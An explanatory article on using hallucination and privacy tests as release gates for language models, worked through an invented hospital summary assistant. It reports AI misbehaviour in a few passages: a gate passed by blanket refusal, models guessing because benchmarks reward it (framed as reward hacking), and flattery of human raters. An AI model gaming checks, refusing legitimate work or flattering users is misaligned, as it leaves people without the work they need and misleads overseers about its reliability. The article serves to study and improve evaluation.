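# Hallucination and privacy tests as release gates for language models

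## What a release gate is

A release gate is a rule, set in advance, that blocks a system's release unless it reaches a specified score on a specified test. The idea comes from software engineering, where teams run automatic checks on changes to their code and hold back the changes that fail. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers, and companies that build products on them, can use release gates to test how often a system makes untrue or unsupported claims and how readily it reveals personal information.

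*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), which proposes a way to tie language models' test scores to automatic release decisions, reports that working teams' quality gates are often ad hoc, so a new version can get worse without anyone noticing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), recommends minimum thresholds as part of the "go/no-go" decision on deployment. NIST links this recommendation to confabulation, its word for hallucination, but not to data privacy.

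### The model and the product

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers called parameters to improve its predictions, and then trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The model writes an answer by making many of these predictions in a row. The answer can be fluent but wrong, because likely words don't always make a true statement.

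Few people use a language model on its own. A product adds instructions that the model receives before every conversation (the system prompt), documents that a search step fetches and places beside the user's question, tools for actions such as sending a message, a memory of earlier sessions, and filters that catch some questions or answers. Engineers call this software a harness or scaffold. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts from four community collections, found mostly operating details such as tool protocols and formatting rules. It recommends that developers number prompt versions and test for regressions.

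These additions can determine whether the same model passes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, reports how often several models leaked data while working in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI tested them with and without an added instruction on when to stop and ask the user for approval. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a leak rate of 14.1% without the instruction and 8.8% with it, so a gate set at 10% would have passed the model only with the instruction. The instruction made no useful difference for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

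Access to documents can matter even more for hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of factual claims that were wrong on three sets of open-ended questions. The highest rate was 37.7% among seven models with web browsing off, and 5.7% among five models with it on. ChatGPT browses by default, but many products that outside developers build on the same models do not. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two smaller OpenAI models, gives the obvious explanation that a model with browsing can look up what it does not hold in its parameters. Without browsing, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, but that figure is a poor guide to how often the model would be wrong in a product that supplies the documents.

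How a product handles its documents may also matter, but the evidence is weaker. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three products on questions about documents and found hallucinations in 2 of 15 answers from Google's NotebookLM, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. The study attributes NotebookLM's lower rate to its explicit citations. The samples are so small, however, that a gap as wide as the one between NotebookLM and ChatGPT would appear about one time in five even if both products hallucinated at the same rate.

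*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, treats safety as a property of the model, harness and setting together, because the same model carries different risks in different harnesses. A release gate therefore has to test the product that people will use, and the model developer's own score can't replace that test.

### The two failures

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or lacks support in the source the system should have relied on. If a patient's notes don't mention allergies but the summary lists "no known allergies", that line is a hallucination even if the patient has none. NIST gives a similar example of a hallucinated summary of patient information that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. NIST considers these errors a natural result of prediction, and more of a problem in long answers and specialist fields.

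For a release gate, a privacy failure is the disclosure of personal information to someone who should not receive it. Sometimes the information comes from the training data. A model can retain specific text from that data in its parameters (memorisation), and a user can get the model to output it (extraction). In a contextual leak, the product legitimately holds the information, in a document or a memory, but passes it to the wrong person. For example, a nurse treating a patient may need to know the patient's HIV status, but a contractor who handles the billing probably does not. NIST adds that a model can also correctly infer sensitive facts about a person by combining scattered pieces of information.

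It makes sense to gate hallucinations and privacy leaks together because both can occur without an attacker and both depend on the domain. A doctor in a hurry can cause either one with an honest question. Only the hospital can say which record counts as the source and which staff may read it, and tests of how much a model helps criminals don't cover either issue.

### The six parts of a gate

Suppose a hospital buys access to a language model and builds an assistant that summarises patient notes for ward staff. This example and its numbers are invented. When someone asks for a summary, the assistant fetches the patient's notes, sends them to the model with the hospital's standing instructions, filters the reply and displays it. Before the wards get access, the hospital writes down a release gate with two tests.

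| Part of the gate | The invented hospital assistant | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | One frozen build: model version, instructions, search settings, filters | A result for some other system than the one that ships |
| Test set | 500 summary requests on invented patient records; 300 requests from users with no right to the record | An impression |
| Grader | Clinicians compare each summary with the record; a program searches the 300 replies for canaries, invented secrets planted in the records so that any appearance proves a leak | Unmarked answers |
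| Metric | Share of the 500 summaries with at least one unsupported statement; share of the 300 replies that contain a canary | Marked answers and an argument about how to add them up |
| Pass mark | At most 10 of 500 (2%); 0 of 300 | A tracked score |
| Consequence | No release, unless the chief medical officer overrides the result in writing | A warning that anyone may ignore |

Both tests here are blocking tests: failure on either one stops the release unless the named person overrides it.

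Freezing the version matters because results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the saved state of the model, the scaffold and the particular run. That is OpenAI's own estimate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A hospital with a 2% limit therefore cannot sensibly test one build and ship another. The same article reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked up OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark in its system card and could not find even the number of test items. The benchmark may be useful inside OpenAI, but an outsider cannot tell what a pass on it would mean.

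The grader needs the same care, because changing it can turn a fail into a pass even when the product hasn't changed. Many teams use a second language model as the grader. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises them to decide beforehand how closely that model must agree with human graders, to check again whenever its provider updates it, and not to let it make the final decision when the stakes are high.

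A release gate can allow overrides. The hospital might have a decent reason to release a build that narrowly failed, for instance because the tool it replaces is worse. But the rule has to specify who makes that decision, or it will fall to whoever most wants to launch.

### What is not a gate

A tracked score is a test result that a developer reports but that does not by itself stop a release. The same test can also be used to block a release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's review of an April 2025 update it had withdrawn, says that the company's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while those for hallucination and deception served more to "track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". OpenAI promised to treat hallucination as a blocking concern from then on. Its GPT-6 Astra card, sixteen months later, reports that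 the model makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged. The card states no pass mark, so the public has only a tracked score, though OpenAI may apply a pass mark internally.

A public leaderboard ranks models on a shared test, but a low rank does not prevent a model's release. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool that cannot meet every evaluation objective. The hospital could reasonably use a leaderboard to choose which model to buy, but the ranking would not measure how the hospital's own assistant handles the hospital's notes.

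*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) uses "release gate" differently, for a filter between the model and the user that holds back each answer until the checks on it have finished. If a check breaks down, the user gets a fixed refusal. A release gate as defined here applies to a whole system before it is used, and such a filter is one component of the build under test.

Monitoring begins after a system passes the release gate. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define it as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. They argue that tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because those tests mostly take place in controlled settings and because the same input can produce different outputs. Monitoring can lead a developer to withdraw a product, but only after people have used it.

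### Hard cases

If the hospital's builds fail repeatedly and the chief medical officer signs an override every time, the gate has all six parts on paper, but failure has no consequence in practice and the hospital is only tracking a score. What happened after each failure shows whether the gate works. A working gate can be overridden occasionally, but not after every failure. A gate that no build has ever failed is harder to judge because there are no failures to examine.

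A pass mark chosen after the score is known does not meet the definition. If the assistant produces 13 bad summaries out of 500 and the hospital then sets a limit of 3%, that limit could not have rejected the build. Pass marks based on the scores of earlier builds, like those in Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), do qualify because they can still reject the next build. "No worse than the version now in use" also qualifies because anyone can work out the number before the test starts, though it allows the new build to fail as often as the current version does.

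In 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when other metrics look good. This is not a release gate, because nobody can say beforehand what would pass. Such a veto still seems worth having, since it might well catch a bad release that scores well on every metric.

A release can be partial. OpenAI tries candidate models on a small number of users before a wider launch. Under Rao and colleagues' definition, those users are already in the monitoring phase, but the trial can still be part of a gate for everyone else if there is a fixed rule for which result stops the wider launch. A release can also be internal. OpenAI introduced blocking alignment evaluations, which test for unwanted behaviour by the model itself, before it made Astra models broadly available to its own staff as coding agents.

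### False passes and false blocks

A gate tests a sample of a system's behaviour, so its result can be wrong. It can pass a system whose true failure rate is above the tolerated level (a false pass) or block one whose true rate is within that level (a false block).

Suppose the invented hospital tolerates unsupported statements in 2% of summaries, so an assistant passes if no more than ten of the 500 summaries contain one. An assistant with a true rate of 3% still has about an 11% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 1.5% has about a 14% chance of failing. A false pass puts patients at risk, but a false block also does harm, since the wards go without a tool that was good enough.

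### Passing by refusing

Neither of the hospital's limits requires the assistant to be useful. An assistant that answered every request with "I cannot help with that" would pass both tests, because it would produce no unsupported summaries and leak nothing.

Milder versions appear in real results. On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The two models got almost the same share right, but gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained (said it did not know or declined to answer) on about half the questions, and o4-mini on about 1%. For trivia, most people would surely prefer the model that abstains, but staff on a hospital ward would soon stop using an assistant that declined to write half of its summaries.

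The remedy is to count refusals of legitimate requests alongside the failures, as OpenAI does for its general safety tests in the Astra card. The invented hospital adds a third condition to its gate, requiring the assistant to return a usable summary for at least 475 of the 500 requests. That rules out blanket refusal, but the hospital still has a harder choice to make about how much of a patient's record the assistant should be able to read. If the model can read the whole record instead of only the last week's notes, it has less to guess but could disclose far more to the wrong person.

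## What counts as a hallucination and how the rate is counted

The hypothetical hospital counts the share of summaries that contain at least one unsupported statement. This rule specifies what the grader checks a statement against and what the tester divides the number of errors by, both of which are often vague in published hallucination rates. Changing either can reverse the ranking of two models.

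### Three reference points

People call a statement a hallucination when it is false about the world, unsupported by the document the user supplied, or inconsistent with the model's training text. A grader needs a different reference to check for each kind.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, uses "hallucination" only for two kinds of error. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input or has no support in it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. *HalluLens* treats a falsehood about the world as a failure of factuality, so a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data is wrong but is not hallucinating. It calls for separate tests of factuality because the tester needs an outside authority on what is true, and that authority can change or be controversial.

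Many researchers disagree with the distinction that Bang and colleagues draw in HalluLens between output that contradicts the training data and output that contradicts external reality. Bang and colleagues criticise two frequently cited surveys for treating factual errors as a type of hallucination. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, define a hallucination as "false information that a language model outputs". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also use the word "extrinsic", but apply it to both kinds of contradiction. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, expressly depart from HalluLens and check answers against authoritative sources.

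The HalluLens distinction between hallucination and factuality is useful to a model developer because the two problems have different remedies. Teaching a model to refuse when it is uncertain reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while giving it documents to search can improve factuality. Outsiders can rarely see the training data, so Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia pages, which they assume most developers have used, and ask about animals and products that do not exist. A hospital cannot use these methods for its own patients. It can only compare the summary with the record, so its gate counts unsupported statements regardless of what the model saw in training.

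### Cases that divide the definitions

The hospital counts "no known allergies" as a hallucination if the notes don't support it, even if the patient has no allergies. Under the lecture's definition it isn't one, because it is true. The HalluLens taxonomy doesn't clearly classify the line, since the input neither supports it (which suggests an intrinsic hallucination) nor refutes it (which suggests an extrinsic one). The hospital should still count it, because a doctor will read the line as a sign that somebody asked the patient.

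The summary omits a penicillin allergy recorded in the notes. Every statement in the summary is true and supported, so the error is not a hallucination under any of the definitions, although it could do more harm than most invented lines. Omissions need their own metric. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one approach in MLCR-AA, a test on long medical records. An answer passes only if at least two of three judge models find that it is complete and that no claim in it contradicts the record. The second condition is looser than the hospital's, because "no known allergies" does not contradict a record that doesn't mention allergies.

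**A real citation attached to the wrong claim.** Suppose the summary gives a potassium level and cites Tuesday's blood test, but the figure comes from Friday's. Citing a test amounts to claiming that it contains the figure, so this is a hallucination about the document even though the figure and the cited test are both real. A grader that checks only whether the cited test exists will miss the error. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis does not give its grading model the cited source files and instructs it to judge citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". That would be a bad rule for this hospital, though it may be a sensible one for a general benchmark.

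Bang and colleagues use questions about the latest Summer Olympics to show the difference between hallucination and factuality. A model trained only on text from before 2024 might answer Tokyo, which is now wrong but agrees with its training data, so they would not call it a hallucination. AA-Omniscience would mark the answer incorrect. Its designers think it reasonable to penalise older knowledge, though fewer than 2% of the questions in the original set depended on information first published in 2025. The hospital has a similar problem when a patient's record lists a drug the patient stopped taking last week. If nobody has updated the record, a summary that lists the drug as current is false but faithful, because the error is in the record. If a later note says that the patient stopped the drug, the same summary contradicts its source.

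**A hedged guess** such as "possible penicillin allergy" is a weaker claim than "penicillin allergy", but it can still mislead the doctor if the notes contain nothing of the kind. AA-Omniscience has four grades: correct, partially correct (such as "25" when the answer is 24.8), incorrect and not attempted. The last applies only when the model gives no answer, so a hedged wrong guess presumably counts as incorrect. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own three categories, correct, incorrect and "I don't know", are a "false trichotomy" that doesn't cover hedging, leaving out doubtful details or asking a question in return. The hospital's simplest rule is to count a hedged statement like any other unless the notes express the same doubt.

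### What to divide by

Two testers who grade every answer the same way can still report very different hallucination rates. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gives 60 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and abstains on 10. Model B gives 20 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and abstains on 75.

| Wrong answers divided by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30/100 = 30% | 5/100 = 5% |
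| Attempted answers | 30/90 = 33% | 5/25 = 20% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 30/40 = 75% | 5/80 = 6% |

All three calculations are called the hallucination rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the first in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their argument in *Nature*. Bang and colleagues use the second. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' documentation of the benchmark's current version, gives the third, which divides incorrect answers by the sum of incorrect, partially correct and unattempted ones.

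The first rate estimates how often a user will get a wrong answer, and the second how much to trust an answer the model gives. The third describes what a model does when it can't answer correctly, so it is a poor criterion for release. Suppose Model A's developer teaches it the answers to the ten questions it had left blank. The model now gets 70 questions right and the same 30 wrong, but its third rate has risen from 75% to 100%.

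The way the rate is counted changes real results just as much. On the short Wikipedia questions in HalluLens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the time and GPT-4o 4%. When they did answer, Llama was wrong 48% of the time and GPT-4o 45%. Recalculated as a share of all questions, the error rates are about 8% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o. As a share of the questions not answered correctly, they are about 9% and 91%. Llama's rate is therefore slightly higher than GPT-4o's by the first measure, about a fifth of it by the second, and about a tenth by the third.

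AA-Omniscience pairs its hallucination rate with a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, and most models score lower on it because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 at its "max" setting has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The earlier Claude Fable 5 also scored high because of accuracy "rather than low hallucinations", according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, at 8%.

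A 4% rate on this measure means that the model gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, because the questions it failed to answer correctly are only part of the total. But the rate doesn't show how many useful answers the model gave. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", which means little without the denominator. One of the two AA-Omniscience measures can also improve while the other worsens. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points over its predecessor on the benchmark while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, as it answered more often when uncertain.

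A model that always abstains gets a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they first tested. A model can also have a low hallucination rate and still give more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues describe Claude 4.5 Haiku as relatively reliable, with 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, but those figures imply that it got about 22% of all the questions wrong.

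The choice of rate matters less for the invented hospital, as long as it sticks to one of the first two. Suppose a build declines 25 of the 500 requests, produces 10 bad summaries and gets the other 465 right. Its hallucination rate is 2.0% of all requests, or 2.1% of the summaries it produced. It would be 29% under the AA-Omniscience formula.

### Claims and responses

A short factual answer is either right or wrong, but a patient summary may contain twenty claims. For the summary, a tester can report either the share of claims that are unsupported or the share of responses with at least one unsupported claim. Kalai and colleagues (2025) count a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error. The long-answer task in HalluLens reports precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and GPT-4o scored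 71%.

The rate per summary can be much higher than the rate per claim. If each of the 20 claims in a summary has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, about 18% of summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim. To meet the hospital's limit of 2% of summaries, the rate per claim would have to be about 0.1%.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. The 500 test summaries contain 10,000 claims, so a 1% rate per claim means 100 unsupported claims. If they fall in 100 different summaries, the rate per summary is 20% and the build fails. If they all fall in five summaries of confusing records, the rate per summary is 1% and the build passes. The rate per claim is also flawed, because a build can lower it by adding harmless true statements, such as the patient's age and ward.

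A wrong dose and a wrong visiting time count equally in both rates. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, gives no credit for a task if the work contains any "material" hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This is close to what the hospital needs, but the hospital would have to write down what counts as material before anyone saw the results.

### Why models guess

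Abstaining would keep many of these errors out of the count, but models often answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time. They attribute such behaviour to how models are trained and how their answers are scored.

The first premise is that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. In its initial training, called pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability to any piece of text. This makes it usable as a judge: classify a text as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. Now test that judge on an equal mix of valid texts and random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

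error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates against one right date and an "I don't know", so the fraction is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with real frequencies for the texts above the threshold. Standard pretraining keeps it small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's fit. A pretrained model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

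The second premise is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays. The argument adapts an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the data contain no errors. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training data repeat them often.

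Invented references fit this half of the argument less well. People mention most publications many times, so few references should be facts that appear only once, yet models are notorious for hallucinating them. Kalai and colleagues (2026) reply that their result is only a lower bound, and that models may also invent references because neural networks store titles less well than databases do.

The argument so far concerns only pretrained models, and further training could in principle remove the errors. In the paper's example, a system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

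They argue that hallucinations survive further training because of how benchmarks score answers. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might well score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

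The final premise is that developers train and select their models to do well on such benchmarks. This is plausible but has the least evidence, because the survey covers how benchmarks award points, not how much those points influenced any particular model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the 2025 argument names two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive not to abstain, without separating them empirically. The newer study tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable ones. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest answer differs between them.

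### A stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose adding a confidence target, t, to each question in those benchmarks. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

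If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer. At 90% the expected score is zero. At 80% it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as the 2026 version has it.)

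Under this scoring, Model A from the earlier example gets 60 − 30 × 9 = −210 and Model B gets 20 − 5 × 9 = −25. Both do worse than a model that never answers. With t = 0.5, the penalty is one point and Model A scores higher, 30 to 15. If neither model changed its answers, the ranking would flip at a penalty of 1.6, or a target of about 0.62. So nobody can say which model is better without first deciding how bad a wrong answer is. Stating the target in the question lets a single model do well at every setting by adjusting how often it abstains.

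In an experiment added to the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree and abstains if they don't. This lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have dropped the safeguard. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised every model's score. It also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but that result is less telling because the researchers then told the model to pick the better answer instead of abstaining.

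Stating the penalty in the instructions helped somewhat by itself. Under a one-point penalty, Grok 4 averaged 0.02 points per question when the instructions did not mention the penalty and 0.22 when they did. But the models still guessed too much, and without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

Stated confidence thresholds are a problem for a release gate because real users rarely give one, as the paper acknowledges. If a hospital adds "answer only if you are 90% confident" to its test questions but not to the assistant's standing instructions, it is testing the assistant under different instructions from those used on the wards. AA-Omniscience scores call for the same caution, because models taking that test are told beforehand that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

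### Objections and later work

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, only continues patterns in text and must always produce some continuation. Its probabilities reflect how common a wording is, not whether the model has the relevant knowledge. Better scoring might therefore change the style of its answers but could not make it abstain when it should. In their experiments, they added an outside program, the Licensing Oracle, which checks each claim against a structured body of facts and makes the model abstain if the claim fails. They report that this prevented all false answers.

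Kalai and colleagues also hold that pretraining produces errors whatever the incentives, so the remaining dispute is whether a model has any usable signal of its own uncertainty. The 2026 results suggest that it does. When GPT-5-mini was told to make its best guess on SimpleQA questions, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Without that instruction, it abstained on most questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Abstaining lowered its right answers by about 6 points and its wrong answers by 56. The share of its attempted answers that were right rose from 22% to 43%, whereas abstaining at random would have left that share unchanged.

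The signal is far from perfect, as more than half of the remaining answers were wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found near-zero confidence scores on questions that models declined to answer but high scores on those they got wrong. A confidence target cannot stop an error that the model makes with high confidence. Ackermann and Emanuilov's advice is sound here, and an external check is worth having wherever a reliable reference exists. However, their oracle needs structured facts, and much of a patient's record is free text.

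*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations for hallucination besides Kalai's. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every possible input. This need not conflict with the database that never hallucinates, because the proof would presumably count "I don't know" as a mismatch. The other explanation is that models are trained on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers have documented systematic flattery in five commercial assistants. If training on ratings is an important cause, better benchmark scoring would leave some of the problem in place.

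Researchers have also tried to train models to follow confidence targets. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), most earlier methods that rewarded abstention assumed a fixed risk tolerance, and the one that put the target in the prompt failed to make models behave differently when the target changed. The paper proposes a training method meant to fix this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to individual claims, so that a model can flag one doubtful step instead of withholding the whole answer. That would be more useful for a patient summary, because a doctor would still have a summary to work from and could check the marked line.

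## Building and grading a hallucination test for one domain

The invented hospital has decided to count summaries with unsupported statements. It still needs 500 test cases that resemble the work on its wards, and a grader accurate enough that its mistakes don't determine the result. Published tests in medicine and law have had problems with both the cases and the grading.

### Why a general test won't do

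*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) argues for domain-specific benchmarks that developers can rerun as they work. The questions, code and scores would be public, and the content would come from experts in the field where people will use the model. Without its own repeatable test, a team has to keep submitting to public leaderboards. The paper cites a research team that claimed a large improvement on a contest's best result in 2015, after submitting 200 models to the scoring data, more than all other entrants combined.

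Their argument for experts rests on a small case study. They collected 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses, then compared expert answers with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on twelve automated metrics. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions. The researchers wrote the medical questions from public resources, and a physician answered them. The physician scored considerably worse than the model on the metrics' combined "total hallucination score", mainly because he made many factual claims. He also cited nothing, and when pressed on what he would cite if he had to, he said "med school", whereas the model often mentioned recognisable medical knowledge.

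This is good evidence against those metrics, which mostly measured wording and style rather than whether a diagnosis was right. It is weaker evidence for involving experts from the start, because the study had only one physician and one old model, and it didn't compare the medical test with a second one built with a physician's help.

Domain tests are useful because an average across domains can hide large differences between them. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering law, research, medicine and coding, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 86% to 29% on medical guidelines but raised it slightly, from 26% to 29%, on coding. Norman and colleagues defend domain tests differently. To the objection that general benchmarks will reduce hallucination anyway, they reply that hallucination is getting worse in newer reasoning models. That reply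 is now weaker, because more capable models hallucinated less on *HalluHard*.

Experts are also expensive, often several hundred dollars an hour. Norman and colleagues respond that this is small compared with the cost of training a model, and that many teams can reuse the experts' work. That is a fair answer for a model developer, but a hospital doesn't train a model, and few others can reuse a test of its own records. Norman and colleagues also doubt that the market will supply enough open tests for specific domains, since a company that paid for one would be helping its competitors. OpenAI has nevertheless published one for clinical work, HealthBench Professional, but no company has much reason to publish one for a particular hospital's notes.

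### Choosing the cases

The hospital should start by writing down who will ask for summaries, which documents the assistant will see and what it should return. Hallucination rates measured for a different use can be far from the hospital's own. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, only two of which tested a system on data from institutions or populations not used to develop it.

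The cases should then resemble the requests staff will make. Fan and colleagues had a language model write exam-style questions from medical guidelines. Such questions work for comparing models, but few nurses ask them. OpenAI built the hallucination test in its GPT-6 Astra card from real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. A 2% limit makes sense only for an ordinary mix of requests. The invented hospital could match the mix of requests its ward staff make now, write the cases about invented patients, and keep requests known to cause errors in a separate set with its own limit.

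Experts have to check the answer key as well as the questions. In a summarization test, the record itself is the key, so clinicians have to check that each invented record is coherent and agree on what it supports. In a question-and-answer test, someone has to write the key, and keys contain mistakes. Fan and colleagues cite an estimated error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA's key. That hardly matters when models get a quarter of the questions wrong, but on a test with a 2% error limit, it could fail a system that answers every question correctly.

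Some requests should have no answer in the record. If nobody asked the patient about allergies, the summary should list them as unrecorded. The hospital has reason to write such cases about real drugs with a missing dose, because a test made up only of invented drugs would probably understate how often the assistant hallucinates. Fan and colleagues tested models on 350 short questions, some about fabricated artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the fabricated items and to hallucinate on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains just enough about a real but rare item to make guessing worthwhile.

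Finally, the hospital should hold back some of the cases. Engineers who see a failed case will adjust the instructions until the assistant passes it, and afterwards that case no longer shows how the assistant handles new patients. Holding cases back conflicts with the call by Norman and colleagues for open questions. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a set of practice cases, but keep the 500 cases used to decide the release away from the people who build the assistant.

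### Doctors checking notes by hand

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) manually evaluated 450 notes written by language models, containing 12,999 sentences. They believed this was the largest manual evaluation of such notes. The notes came from 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, in which a model, mostly GPT-4, wrote notes from transcripts of mock primary care appointments under varying instructions.

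Fifty doctors checked the notes after training and a short quiz. Two of them reviewed each note, comparing every sentence with the transcript and marking it as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. They also looked for clinically relevant points in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

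The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%, and 84 of them were major. The invented hospital's 2% limit applies to the share of summaries that contain a hallucination, so a sentence rate below 2% is not a pass. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if each hallucination fell in a different note, 42% of the notes contained one. Even if the errors clustered heavily, the rate per note would be far above 2%.

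Omissions were more common than hallucinations, affecting 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely to be major (44%, against 17% of omissions). But there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a gate that tested only for hallucination would have missed about three quarters of the major errors.

Sorting errors into major and minor is the simplest way to weight them by harm. Asgari and colleagues combined the likelihood of each error with its possible consequences, from inconvenience to the deaths of several patients. Their likelihood bands are too broad for a pass mark, since everything from 10% to 60% is "medium". *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts another method from engineering, which lists the ways a system can fail and ranks them by importance.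 Either method could help the invented hospital decide what counts as major. The hospital should then set two limits, say 2 of 500 summaries with a major hallucination and 10 of 500 with any, because in a single weighted total a few corrected visiting times could offset a wrong dose.

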